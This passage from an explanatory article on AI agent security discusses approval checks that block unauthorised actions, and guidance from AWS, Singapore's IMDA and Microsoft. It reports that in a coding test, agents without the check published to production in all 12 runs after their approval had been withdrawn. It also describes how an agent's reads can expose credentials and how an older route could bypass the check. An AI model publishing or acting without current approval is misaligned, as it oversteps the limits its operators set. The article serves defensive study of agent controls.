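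Agents can still do other approved work when the check blocks an action. In a separate coding test, GPT, Fable and Sonnet lost their approval to publish to production without notice in 12 runs. Without the check, the agents published anyway in all 12. With the check, none did, and in 11 of another 12 runs the agent published to a test site for which it had separate approval, as its instructions allowed.

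In the backup example, the deployment token would no longer be enough on its own, because production would also require a current approval for the exact code. The check wouldn't stop the two reads, since both are approved, and it can't take back information the agent has already seen. Santos-Grueiro also assumes that every change goes through the check and that the policy lists every fact that matters. An older route into production that skips the check would still accept the stolen token.

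### Official guidance

Amazon Web Services' Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix recommends mandatory human oversight and systems that automatically reduce an agent's autonomy after a security event. The framework for AI agents from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority focuses more on how agents interact, and warns that agents working together can produce unpredictable results and failures that spread from one system to another.

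Amazon's advice suits an agent whose behaviour gets worse gradually, but it may be too slow for an attack like the five-minute theft from Azure Key Vault. Reducing an agent's permissions doesn't cancel a credential it has already copied, so an automatic response would also have to revoke any credentials the agent could have read.

Singapore warns about agents that pool what they can read, a risk that reviewing each agent separately would miss, but it doesn't say which pairs of agents a company should worry about. Microsoft advises analysing an agent's permissions together. This is closer to computing a closure, provided the analysis also covers the passwords and keys in the files those permissions let the agent open.
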